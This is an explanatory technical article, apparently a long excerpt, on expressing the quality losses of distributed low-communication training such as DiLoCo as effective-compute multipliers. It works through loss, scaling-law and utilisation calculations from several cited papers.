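# Expressing the losses of distributed AI training as effective-compute multipliers

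## Training across slow links and the quality gap it leaves

Distributed AI training here means training one model on chips at several sites with only slow links between them. Developers have traditionally trained large language models in a single data centre, where fast links join thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that some now want to spread out because large companies struggle to secure enough electricity in one place and smaller developers hope to pool spare chips over the internet. The standard training method moves far too much data for slow links to carry. The usual remedy is to exchange data less often, which tends to produce a slightly worse model for the same amount of computation. An effective-compute multiplier expresses that loss as one number, so an analyst can describe a run as worth, say, 80% of its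 compute.

### One training step, and why it needs fast links

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. In each training step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, compare the predicted probabilities with the tokens that actually follow, and work backwards to find the gradient, which measures how strongly, and in which direction, each parameter affects the error. An optimiser then changes each parameter slightly to reduce the error. The usual choice, AdamW, sets the size of each change using running averages of past gradients.

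In data-parallel training, the standard method, many groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process a share of the batch. Before updating any parameters, the groups exchange their gradients and average them. Every copy then gets the same update, so the copies stay identical and the cluster trains the model as one large machine would. The gradient has one number per parameter, so it is as large as the model, and the groups must exchange it at every step.

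Epoch AI estimated how long this would take for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per number, and with each site both sending and receiving, one step moves 671 billion × 32 × 2, or about 43 trillion bits. A home upload link of 60 megabits per second would need about eight days for that, so the roughly 235,000 steps of the real run would take some 5,000 years. Even a 10 gigabit per second link between data centres would need 72 minutes per step. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, estimate that the computing part of a step for this model takes about 20 seconds. Compute utilisation, the share of time the chips spend computing, would therefore be less than half a percent.

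A test on real hardware supports this. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, Google DeepMind, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips spread across the United States. Data-parallel training ran at least 10 to 20 times slower than the team's low-communication method. The team had reserved no extra bandwidth for the test and calls the comparison somewhat contrived. Data-parallel training would be slowed less for a company that planned its network in advance.

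### How DiLoCo works

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) is the best-known method for training across slow links. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard, Feng and colleagues adapted it from federated learning, a family of methods for training on many separate devices without gathering their data in one place. Its two main settings are the replica count M, which is the number of model copies that train separately, and the synchronisation interval H, which is the number of steps each copy takes between merges.

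1. Every site starts from the same shared model, with parameters θ.
2. Each site trains its replica for H ordinary steps on its own share of the data, usually with AdamW as the "inner" optimiser. In comparisons at equal compute, each replica processes 1/M of the total batch. Nothing crosses the slow links during these steps.
3. Each site subtracts its finished replica from the starting point: Δₘ = θ − θₘ. The result has one number per parameter and records how far H steps have moved it.
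4. The sites exchange these differences and average them into a single Δ.
5. An "outer" optimiser applies Δ to the starting point as if it were a gradient. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum for this. In its common form, v ← μv + Δ and then θ ← θ − η(Δ + μv). Here v is a fading memory of earlier rounds, μ sets how slowly it fades (Charles and colleagues use 0.9), and η is the outer learning rate, which scales the whole move.
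6. Every site replaces its replica with the merged model and begins the next round. The running averages inside AdamW stay where they are, and the sites never merge them.

Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00 and two replicas bring it to 0.90 and 0.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, so their average, Δ, is 0.07, and averaging the replicas would put the parameter at 0.93. If earlier rounds also pushed it downwards, momentum (with η at 1) carries it below 0.93. Douillard and colleagues found that plain averaging performed poorly and that Nesterov momentum gave the best results of the outer optimisers they tried. Charles and colleagues note that Δ is generally not the gradient of any function, so the theory is shakier than the empirical results.

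A merge moves as much data as one data-parallel exchange, but it happens only once every H steps. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, with H at 500 as in the original DiLoCo experiments, 72 minutes of transfer would follow about 2 hours and 47 minutes of computing. This raises compute utilisation to about 70%, from under half a percent with an exchange at every step. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) shrank each transmitted number to four bits and saw no loss of quality in models of up to about a billion parameters. Four-bit numbers would raise utilisation in the example to about 95%. At H = 30, the interval Charles and colleagues used for most of their measurements, utilisation would be only about 12% without compression. Slow links therefore favour long intervals, which tend to reduce model quality.

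### Why replicas drift apart, and what averaging loses

After the first local step, the replicas differ. Each batch is a small random sample of text, so each replica's gradient consists of a part common to all replicas and some noise of its own. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) derives, for plain gradient descent, that the common part cancels when a replica is compared with the group average, and that the noise drives the remaining deviation. The curvature of the loss surface (the error as a function of all the parameters) then determines how these deviations grow or shrink from step to step.

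*AutoLoCo* (2026) calls this spreading out from a common starting point "worker drift". In runs from *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) that merged every 100 steps, the distance between replicas rose quickly after each merge, levelled off, and returned to zero at the next. Replicas drift even when the sites hold the same kinds of data. Douillard and colleagues compared a random split of the text with one that gave each replica its own cluster of similar documents, and the final models were of comparable quality.

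Averaging drifted replicas works because models that start from a common checkpoint tend to stay in the same basin of the loss surface, so a model halfway between them is usually still a good one. But the replicas compute their later gradients at parameter values that a synchronised run would not have reached. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) explains that the longer the replicas train apart, the less their average update resembles the one tight synchronisation would have produced. It compares this damage to the interference between separately fine-tuned models, which gets worse as more models are merged or as they train apart for longer.

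Averaging also shortens the update. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that the replicas' differences were nearly at right angles to one another, and the average of M such vectors of equal length is only 1/√M as long as each one, or a quarter as long with 16 replicas. Developers can mostly correct this by retuning the outer optimiser or by averaging lengths and directions separately, as the team did. With 16 replicas of a 2-billion-parameter model, using separate averaging for everything except the embedding layer, which turns tokens into numbers, raised the model's average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5.

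Some of the loss is not caused by drift. Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling* that optimisers such as AdamW rescale each gradient, and that rescaling before averaging gives a different result from rescaling after. An optimiser that keeps only the sign of each number is an extreme case. If two replicas compute gradients of +1.0 and −0.2 for the same parameter, their signs cancel and the average update is zero, whereas data-parallel training averages the gradients first, gets +0.4, and moves the parameter. The discrepancy appears at the first step, even with identical replicas and identically distributed data. Smaller batches add to it, because each of the M replicas estimates the scale of its gradients from only 1/M of the tokens.

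Drift explains only part of the quality gap, which is the difference in a chosen quality measure between a distributed run and a centralised run with the same compute. At equal compute, Charles and colleagues found that eight-replica runs had 3.9% higher error than data-parallel training for a 35-million-parameter model and 1.1% higher error for a 2.4-billion-parameter model, while two replicas sometimes did slightly better than data-parallel training. They also varied H, the number of steps between merges, from 1 to 300. From 5 steps upwards, error rose with H, as drift would suggest, but merging at every step was the worst setting of all, which drift cannot explain.

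### Measuring quality and compute

The most common quality measure is the loss, the average error in predicting the next token, so lower is better. If a model gives a probability of 0.25 to the token that actually comes next, the loss on that token is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. Researchers average this over held-out text, which they don't use in training. As an upper reference point, *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) gives a starting loss of 10.37 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which is the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability.

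Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss. One can read it as the number of equally likely options that would leave the model equally uncertain. In the experiments of Charles and colleagues, the 2.4-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.326 with data-parallel training and 2.351 with eight replicas, which correspond to perplexities of about 10.2 and 10.5. The gap is 1.1% in loss but 2.5% in perplexity, so a percentage gap is hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

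Compute has a simpler unit. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. The standard estimate is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the token budget, the total number of training tokens that all replicas process together. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) as each token passes forward through the model, and about four more on the way back, when the chips compute the gradient. INTELLECT-1, a model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet, has 10 billion parameters and used a trillion tokens. That makes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹², or 6 × 10²² FLOP.

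Neither M nor H appears in the formula. A data-parallel run and a DiLoCo run with the same model size and token budget have the same FLOP count, even when one of the two models is worse. To connect the count with quality one needs a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts loss from model size, data or compute. The best known comes from the Chinchilla study, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 after training more than 400 models of 44 million to 16 billion parameters:

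L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The term A/N^α falls as the model grows, and B/D^β falls as it trains on more data. E is the irreducible loss, which the formula predicts would remain with unlimited parameters and tokens. It is above zero because text is never fully predictable.

With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, and the loss is lowest at some balance between model size and data. In the Chinchilla study, that balance was about 20 tokens per parameter. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the study's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, refitted its loss formula under three interpretations of those counts, and still got a ratio of about 20. Substituting D = 20N into the compute formula C = 6ND gives C = 120N², so a model twice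 as large needs four times the compute. By this rule, a 10-billion-parameter model would use 200 billion tokens and 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

The Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, but developers often have other aims. A small model takes less compute to run, so it can be worth overtraining it, which means using far more tokens than the rule recommends. INTELLECT-1 was trained on 100 tokens per parameter, five times the Chinchilla amount, while most of the controlled comparisons of DiLoCo by Charles and colleagues use exactly 20.

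*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes large data centres as an attractive lever for governance because they are easy to detect and few organisations own them. Training across many sites weakens that lever, by an amount that depends partly on how good the resulting models are. Rules on AI compute set limits in FLOP, which can't be compared directly with a 1.1% higher loss, so policy analysts restate the quality gap as a single multiplier: the centralised compute that would give the same quality, divided by the compute the distributed run used.

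## What an effective-compute multiplier measures

The effective-compute multiplier q compares the amounts of compute that centralised and distributed training need to reach the same loss. On a graph of loss against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale, the curves for centralised and distributed runs both slope downwards, and the distributed curve usually lies slightly higher. The vertical distance between the curves is the quality gap, and the horizontal distance gives q.

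Let C_cen(ℓ) be the compute that centralised training needs to reach a loss of ℓ, and C_dis(ℓ) the compute that distributed training needs. Then

q(ℓ) = C_cen(ℓ) / C_dis(ℓ)

If centralised training reaches a loss of 2.35 with 8 units of compute and distributed training needs 10, q at that loss is 0.8 and the compute penalty, 1/q, is 1.25. The value of q can also exceed 1. Charles and colleagues tried DiLoCo with a single replica, which has no other copies to merge with and applies the outer optimiser's momentum every H steps. It reached a slightly lower loss than data-parallel training at all seven model sizes they tuned.

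### Two readings of the same gap

Suppose a centralised run and a distributed run use the same compute and the distributed one ends with a higher loss. The "worth" reading uses the centralised loss curve to find how much centralised compute would have produced the distributed run's loss, as in "the run was worth 80% of its compute". A regulator who knows a distributed run's FLOP count and wants its centralised equivalent needs this reading. The "catch-up" reading uses the distributed curve to find how much distributed compute it would take to reach the centralised run's loss, which is what a developer needs to know to match a rival's centralised model.

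In an example with invented numbers, a centralised run and a distributed run each use 100 units of compute, and the distributed run's loss is 0.04 higher. Near that point, centralised loss falls by 0.08 with each doubling of compute and distributed loss by 0.10. On the centralised curve, 0.04 is half a doubling, so a centralised run would need 71 units to reach the distributed run's loss, and q is 0.71. On the distributed curve, 0.04 is 0.4 of a doubling, so a distributed run would need 132 units to reach the centralised run's loss, and q is 0.76. The two values of q agree when the curves are parallel.

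If both curves are power laws, loss falls in proportion to C^−a in centralised runs and C^−b in distributed ones. When the distributed loss is g times the centralised loss at equal compute, the worth reading is g^(−1/a) and the catch-up reading is g^(−1/b).

Measured slopes differ slightly. Charles and colleagues fitted loss against model size N and found that it fell as N^−0.0953 for data-parallel training and as N^−0.1018 for DiLoCo with eight replicas. The distributed curve is about 7% steeper, so the quality gap narrows as models get larger. With those slopes, a multiplier of 0.80 under the worth reading would be 0.81 under the catch-up reading.

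Real loss curves also flatten as the number of training tokens grows. Douillard and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25, 100 and 250 billion tokens, and the data-parallel losses were 2.67, 2.52 and 2.45. The loss fell by about 0.075 per doubling of tokens over the first interval and 0.053 over the second. Catching up happens at higher token counts, where each doubling reduces the loss by less, so the flattening makes the catch-up reading look worse. In this case it works against the effect of the steeper distributed slope.

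The curves also need a rule for how extra compute is spent. In the fits by Charles and colleagues, model size and token count grow together at 20 tokens per parameter. In the runs by Douillard and colleagues, model size stays fixed and only the token count grows. These rules give different curves, so the same quality gap can give a different q on each.

### Earlier uses of the idea

Researchers were rating methods by the compute they save well before DiLoCo. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations that later methods needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition model. By 2019 the number had fallen 44-fold. They also multiplied such savings by the growth in raw compute of the largest training runs, and called the product effective compute. Between 2012 and 2018 raw compute grew about 300,000-fold and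 efficiency about 25-fold, so effective compute grew about 7.5 million-fold.

Ho and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to language models in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Using more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023, they estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14 months. They modeled better algorithms as a factor that multiplies physical compute.

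*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) covers techniques applied after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning, better prompting and access to tools. It defines a technique's compute-equivalent gain as the increase in training compute that would have improved the original model by the same amount. Most of the techniques it surveys have gains above 5. The gain is measured along the curve of the unimproved method, so it is a "worth" reading. Similarly, q can be thought of as the compute-equivalent gain of switching to distributed training, which is usually below 1.

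In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a fuller safety assessment when a model was at least four times ahead in "Effective Compute", a measure covering both FLOP and algorithmic improvements. Researchers were also questioning whether one multiplier can hold at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the advantage of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, over the older LSTM design grows with compute because their loss curves have different slopes, so a multiplier measured on small models would have understated the advantage at larger scales. Papers on distributed training mostly report the quantities needed to calculate a multiplier, but not the multiplier itself. The 2025 papers on DiLoCo's scaling and streaming variant, and the 2026 papers on its decoupled and gossip variants, report a loss or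 test score at a fixed token budget alongside a figure for how busy the chips were.

### Idle chips and operations that are worth less

That second figure measures a separate loss. While chips wait for data they perform no operations, and this lowers compute utilisation. When replicas drift apart, the chips perform all their operations but each one improves the model less, and this lowers q. The two losses multiply:

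effective compute = what the chips could have performed × compute utilisation × q

Suppose the chips at all sites could perform 1,000 units of compute in the time available. If they wait 10% of the time, they perform 900. If q is 0.8, those 900 are equivalent to 720 units of centralised compute.

It is easy to count idle time twice or leave it out. The standard estimate C = 6ND uses the tokens that the chips processed, so it gives 900 here and already excludes idle time. Multiplying it by both q and the utilisation of 0.9 gives 648, which is too low. An estimate based on the number of chips and the length of the run includes idle time, so applying q alone gives 800, which is too high. If the quality curves are drawn against hours instead of FLOP, the horizontal distance between them includes waiting, and multiplying by utilisation afterwards would count it twice.

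"Utilisation" can also mean FLOP utilisation, the fraction of their advertised speed that chips reach while they are computing. Chips don't reach the full speed even then. FLOP utilisation is the main output of the tool that Erdil and Besiroglu (2024) describe in *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator*. Charles and colleagues assumed 60% of peak speed in their bandwidth estimates. Centralised runs also fall short of peak speed, so this shortfall cancels out when they are compared with distributed runs, unless distribution makes it worse. Time spent waiting for distant sites is an additional loss.

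*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports an experiment in which utilisation rose while model quality fell. The Google DeepMind team trained a 2-billion-parameter model with eight replicas on two types of chip, so some replicas ran faster than others. They measured goodput, the share of allocated cluster time spent on useful training steps, which falls when hardware failures cause lost time. When every merge waited for all eight replicas, goodput was 84%, and the model averaged 54.4 on text benchmarks and 37.6 on image benchmarks. When a merge went ahead as soon as one replica had reported, goodput rose to 100%, but the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7. Most of those merges contained the work of a single replica. The team then added a short waiting window that overlapped with ongoing computation. Goodput stayed at 100% and the scores recovered to 55.3 and 37.0.

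Centralised training also loses time, sometimes more than distributed training. For a 5-billion-parameter model, the same team simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. Data-parallel training that could continue on fewer chips had a goodput of 58%, against 88% for eight separate replicas, and their average text scores were almost identical, at 69.7 and 69.8. The distributed run therefore got about 1.5 times as much useful work from each chip-hour. The team chose the chip count arbitrarily and deliberately set a high failure rate, so the 1.5 is weak evidence about any existing cluster. But a multiplier comparing distributed and centralised runs on the same chips should be q times the ratio of distributed to centralised utilisation, without assuming that the centralised figure is 100%.

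### How a longer interval trades quality for time

A longer synchronisation interval H reduces waiting but increases drift. If a step takes S seconds and each merge makes the chips wait W seconds, utilisation is HS / (HS + W).

Charles and colleagues simulated the bandwidth that different intervals would require for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, with 26 seconds of computing per step. The table gives the bandwidth, in gigabits per second, needed for each level of compute utilisation.

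| Utilisation | Data-parallel | DiLoCo, H = 10 | DiLoCo, H = 50 | DiLoCo, H = 100 | DiLoCo, H = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 126.5 | 19.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 80% | 222.3 | 72.0 | 13.3 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 90% | 268.3 | 126.5 | 28.1 | 16.0 | 6.2 |
| 95% | 323.8 | 184.2 | 59.6 | 33.9 | 13.3 |
| 99% | 323.8 | 268.3 | 184.2 | 126.5 | 59.6 |

Adjacent possible values are about 21% apart, so small differences between entries are not meaningful. The entries are also optimistic, since the H = 100 column implies only about 12 or 13 bits of traffic per parameter at each merge. Sending 32-bit numbers both ways, as in the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example, takes 64 bits and would need about five times the bandwidth.

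Raising utilisation by the last few points takes much more bandwidth. At H = 100, going from 50% to 95% takes 17 times the bandwidth, because the wait must shrink from the full length of the computing time to one nineteenth of it. Lengthening the interval H raises utilisation without a faster link. At 13.3 gigabits per second, utilisation is 80% at H = 50 and 95% at H = 300.

The longer interval also lowers q. In this example it lets the chips perform 19% more operations per hour, so it is worthwhile as long as q at H = 300 is at least 84% of q at H = 50. Charles and colleagues found that loss rose less steeply with H in larger models. Their models had far fewer than 405 billion parameters, so concluding that q would stay above the break-even point at that size requires extrapolation.

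In *OpenDiLoCo*, Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann (2024) measured both losses on real hardware. They trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model at four sites, in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, with eight GPUs at each and links of 127 to 935 megabits per second. Each site trained alone for 500 steps, which took about 67.5 minutes, and the sites then spent about 300 seconds averaging their results. Synchronisation took 6.9% of the total training time, and the faster sites lost a little more time waiting for the slower ones.

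The 6.9% does not measure the quality of the model. In runs at equal compute, the team measured a perplexity of 10.52 for data-parallel training, 10.76 for DiLoCo with H = 125 and 11.14 with H = 500. Merging every 125 steps over the same intercontinental links would have added a 300-second wait after every 17 minutes of computing, so waiting would have taken about 23% of the time. Merging every 500 steps instead made the chips about 21% more productive per hour, but it was the better choice only if the rise in perplexity from 10.76 to 11.14 lowered q by less than about 17%.

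### Training while the data travels

In the original DiLoCo, every site stops training during a merge. Streaming DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes most of that wait. It splits the model into fragments of three layers each and merges them at different times. Each fragment still merges once every H steps, so total traffic stays the same, but the link no longer has to carry the whole model at once. Sites keep training while a fragment is in transit, then blend the merged version with their locally trained version when it arrives. The method also uses the four-bit compression mentioned earlier.

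For a 100-billion-parameter model with H = 100, the simulated bandwidth needed for 95% utilisation fell with each change in method. Data-parallel training needed 390.7 gigabits per second and plain DiLoCo 49.4. Fragments reduced this to 11.0, then overlapping to 5.2 and four-bit numbers to 1.1. In tests on a 500-million-parameter model, overlapping communication with up to ten training steps raised the loss by less than 0.2%, so the overlap reduced idle time but slightly lowered q.

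Kale, Douillard and Donchev (2025), in *Eager Updates For Overlapped Communication and Computation in DiLoCo*, extended the overlap to a whole round of H steps. Applying each merge one round late raised a 500-million-parameter model's loss to 3.01, from 2.67 with no overlap. In the "eager" version, a site uses its own latest difference immediately and combines it with the other sites' differences from the round before. They estimated that training a 1-billion-parameter model this way on 25 billion tokens over a 1-gigabit-per-second link would take 0.67 hours, the same as with unlimited bandwidth, compared with 0.88 hours for Streaming DiLoCo with one step of overlap. But the eager version's loss was 2.69, against 2.66 for the streaming version. On 250 billion tokens, the gap in loss shrank to 0.01.

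*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Pluralis Research, 2026) splits each merge into two parts. The first averages all the replicas' parameters in the background during the next round. The second, which is optional, pauses the sites while random pairs average their latest updates. Each site starts a round from its own newest copy, so it never applies an old update, but the starting points differ slightly between sites.

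The experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on eight single-GPU workers, with utilisation simulated at home-internet speeds. The table gives perplexity after 10 billion tokens and utilisation at 200 megabits per second. "Background averaging" leaves out the pause for pairs.

| Method | H | Perplexity | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | – | 17.53 | 1% |
| DiLoCo | 100 | 18.65 | 53% |
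| Background averaging | 100 | 19.42 | 100% |
| DiLoCo | 500 | 22.67 | 85% |
| Background averaging | 500 | 23.17 | 100% |
| DiLoCo | 1,000 | 28.17 | 92% |
| Background averaging | 1,000 | 28.65 | 100% |

Starting from DiLoCo at H = 100, moving the averaging into the background raised utilisation by 47 points and perplexity by 0.77. Lengthening the interval to 500 steps instead raised utilisation by 32 points and perplexity by 4.02. In this setting, overlap is clearly the better way to keep the chips busy. The rise in perplexity at long intervals is probably overstated, though. At this batch size, 10 billion tokens is only about 19,000 steps, so a run with H = 1,000 merges about 19 times. The team also used the same outer learning rate throughout, whereas Charles and colleagues found that the best rate rises with H.

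The team calculated that overlap eliminates the wait for background averaging only when H is at least about 90 at 200 megabits per second, or about 180 at 100. On much slower links, utilisation can fall below that of ordinary DiLoCo if the sites also pause to communicate in pairs, because this adds a second round of communication.

### Cost, elapsed time and the value of one more site

The multiplier compares amounts of computation and leaves out prices. If chips at spare sites rent for half the usual price, a distributed run with 90% utilisation and a q of 0.8 gets 72% of the effective compute for 50% of the rent, so it costs less per unit of effective compute. Distributed training can also add costs, such as memory. Douillard and colleagues calculate that DiLoCo holds 66% more data in memory than data-parallel training because it also keeps the last shared model and the outer momentum.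 If the model is synchronised in fragments, most of the extra data can sit in cheaper memory, and a 100-billion-parameter model needs about 2% more fast memory. A run with high utilisation can still be expensive. Erdil and Besiroglu simulated the largest three-month run possible on the graphics cards that trained AlexNet in 2012. It could have reached 10²⁶ FLOP with utilisation above 80% of the peak, but it would have needed 16 million cards costing around $5 billion.

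Elapsed time depends on how many chips work at once. Charles and colleagues model it as the total FLOP divided by the chips' combined speed, plus the time for exchanges within each site at every step and between sites at every Hth step. This sum doesn't depend on the quality of the trained model, so two runs with the same FLOP count and the same q can finish months apart.

The scavenging experiments in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* test this directly. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens and let extra chips join for half of the computation. With three times as many extra chips as regular ones, the decoupled run finished in 0.62 of the normal time, almost exactly the ideal. Its text score was 60.7, against 60.6 without the extra chips. Data-parallel training with the same extra chips took 0.80 of the normal time. With only 25% more chips,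 data-parallel training became 7% slower, since preparing the new chips and exchanging gradients with them took more time than the extra chips saved.

q is an average over all the sites in a run, so it does not give the value of adding a site. Suppose each site supplies one unit of compute and q is 0.95 with four sites and 0.85 with eight. The four-site run is worth 3.8 units and the eight-site run 6.8, so the four additional sites contribute 3.0 units, or 0.75 each. Valuing them at 0.85 each would overstate their contribution. If q fell to 0.475 with eight sites, the extra four would add nothing.

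In a joint fit across their model sizes, Charles and colleagues found that each doubling of the replica count raised the loss by about 0.8% at the same total compute. The value of extra replicas also depends on the length of the run. Jaghouar and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter model with eight replicas for 88,000 steps and reached a perplexity of 13.73, nearly the same as the 13.68 of data-parallel training with the same compute. But after 44,000 steps, the eight-replica model was clearly behind a data-parallel run of the same size, and the team judged that four replicas would have been more efficient for a run that short.

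## Converting a difference in loss into compute

Converting a quality gap into compute requires the slope of the centralised loss curve, which a comparison at one model size doesn't give. Charles and colleagues trained the same family of models at seven sizes, with and without DiLoCo, so their data give both the gap and the slope. Except for Epoch AI's figure of 1.5, the penalties and values of q in the rest of this discussion are calculated from the numbers Charles and colleagues report.

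### The runs

The seven sizes run from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. At each size, the team trained one model with data-parallel training and others with DiLoCo at M = 1, 2, 4 and 8, merging every 30 steps. All the text came from C4, a large public collection of web pages, and the team measured loss on C4's held-out portion. Every run used 20 tokens per parameter, so the 2.4-billion-parameter models trained on 48 billion tokens. (The paper lists 70 million tokens for the smallest model, a tenth of what the rule gives, which is probably a misprint.)

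For each combination of size and method, the team swept learning rates in factors of √2, batch sizes in factors of 2 and, for DiLoCo, five outer learning rates. They widened the grid until the best setting no longer lay at its edge, then kept the lowest loss. A conversion therefore compares the best centralised run they found with the best distributed one.

The table gives the losses for the two largest model sizes. The last two columns convert the losses at 2.4 billion parameters into a compute penalty and a multiplier relative to data-parallel training.

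| Method | Loss, 1.3B parameters | Loss, 2.4B parameters | Compute penalty at 2.4B | q at 2.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 2.460 | 2.326 | 1 | 1 |
| DiLoCo, M = 1 | 2.451 | 2.317 | 0.92 | 1.09 |
| DiLoCo, M = 2 | 2.464 | 2.323 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| DiLoCo, M = 4 | 2.472 | 2.332 | 1.06 | 0.95 |
| DiLoCo, M = 8 | 2.493 | 2.351 | 1.26 | 0.79 |

### Taking the slope from two neighbouring runs

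The penalty of 1.26 for eight replicas comes from the slope of the centralised curve between the two sizes.

1. At 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 120N². The 1.3-billion-parameter runs took about 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the 2.4-billion-parameter runs about 6.9 × 10²⁰, which is 3.4 times as much.
2. Over that interval, the data-parallel loss fell from 2.460 to 2.326. If loss is proportional to C^−a, then a = ln(2.460/2.326) / ln(3.41), or about 0.0457.
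3. The eight-replica loss is 2.351/2.326 = 1.0107 times the data-parallel loss.
4. The compute penalty is 1.0107^(1/0.0457), or 1.0107 raised to the power 21.9, which is 1.26.

So the eight-replica run was equivalent to about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP of data-parallel training. A centralised model of about 2.1 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, should reach the same loss.

This estimate changes little with the assumed loss curve or the slope used. The centralised run that would match the distributed one lies between two runs that the team carried out, so the calculation only interpolates. If the loss is instead a straight line against the logarithm of compute, the penalty is still 1.26. Slopes from the next two intervals down, between 335 million and 1.3 billion parameters, give 1.25 and 1.28. The catch-up reading, which uses the slope of the eight-replica runs, gives 1.25.

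### Why a 1% gap in loss is not a 1% loss of compute

With an exponent of 0.0457, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3.1%. A run whose loss is 1% too high therefore needs about 24% more compute to close the gap, and a run whose loss is 2% too high needs about 54% more. Treating a run with a 1.1% higher loss as worth 98.9% of its compute would understate the shortfall about twentyfold.

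*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a paper on removing dangerous knowledge from language models, points out that cutting the loss from 10 to 9 takes far less data and compute than cutting it from 3 to 2, because the first only improves slightly on near-random guessing, while a model at a loss of 3 already performs well. The researchers therefore trained four ordinary models of 34 to 254 million parameters, fitted loss as a power of compute, and reported each method's result as the compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. They fitted separate curves for biology, related subjects and general knowledge, because the same gap in loss can represent different amounts of compute on different kinds of text.

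The conversion also gives the same answer whether researchers report loss or perplexity. Perplexity falls whenever loss falls, so the centralised run that matches the distributed run's loss also matches its perplexity. A power law through the perplexities of the two centralised runs again gives a penalty of 1.26.

### What the joint power law gives

Charles and colleagues also fitted one formula to all their DiLoCo results at once:

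L(N, M) = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

The loss falls as the model grows but rises with the number of replicas. To match the loss of a one-replica run, an eight-replica run needs a model larger by a factor of 8^(0.0116/0.0985), which is 1.28. At 20 tokens per parameter, it also trains on 1.28 times as many tokens, so the compute penalty is 1.28², or 1.63. The corresponding q is 0.61.

The joint law and the local slope use the same experiments, but one gives a penalty of 63% and the other 26%. Changing one part of the calculation at a time shows where the difference comes from.

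- **The baseline.** The joint law covers only DiLoCo runs, so its "one replica" is DiLoCo with M = 1 and not data-parallel training. At 2.4 billion parameters the one-replica run had the lower loss, 2.317 against 2.326. Measuring the eight-replica run against it raises the penalty from 1.26 to 1.37.
- **The size of the gap.** The law has a single exponent for M, which makes the gap between one and eight replicas 2.4% at every model size. The measured gap at 2.4 billion parameters is 1.5%, and the law's figure is higher because the smaller models had larger gaps. Using 2.4% raises the penalty from 1.37 to 1.69.
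- **The slope.** The law's loss falls slightly faster with compute than the loss between the two largest runs, which brings 1.69 down to 1.63.

The law also fits the largest models imperfectly. For 2.4 billion parameters, it predicts a loss of about 2.290 with one replica and 2.346 with eight, but the team measured 2.317 and 2.351. The prediction is nearly right for eight replicas and too low for one, so the law overstates the difference between them. It also implies that each doubling of the replica count requires about 18% more compute to reach the same loss. The measured runs at this size imply about 6% more from one replica to two, 9% from two to four and 19% from four to eight.

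Charles and colleagues wanted the law to predict losses and good settings for larger models. An error of 1% in the loss is small for that purpose but large for a compute multiplier. In one test, they fitted the laws to models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and then predicted the losses at 2.4 billion. The joint law and the separate laws for each M both had an average error of about 1.2%. That is slightly more than the whole gap in loss between data-parallel training and eight replicas, although some of the error probably affects all replica counts alike and cancels when two predictions are compared.

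They then tried other formulas on the same held-out losses. The joint power law missed by 0.44% on average, and a version in which the exponent on model size varies with M missed by 0.25%. At the local slope, these errors correspond to roughly 10% and 6% of compute. The team used the held-out losses to choose among 256 fits of each formula, so the errors are biased low for all of them. Their paper leaves open which formula is right.

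### Epoch AI's figure of 1.5

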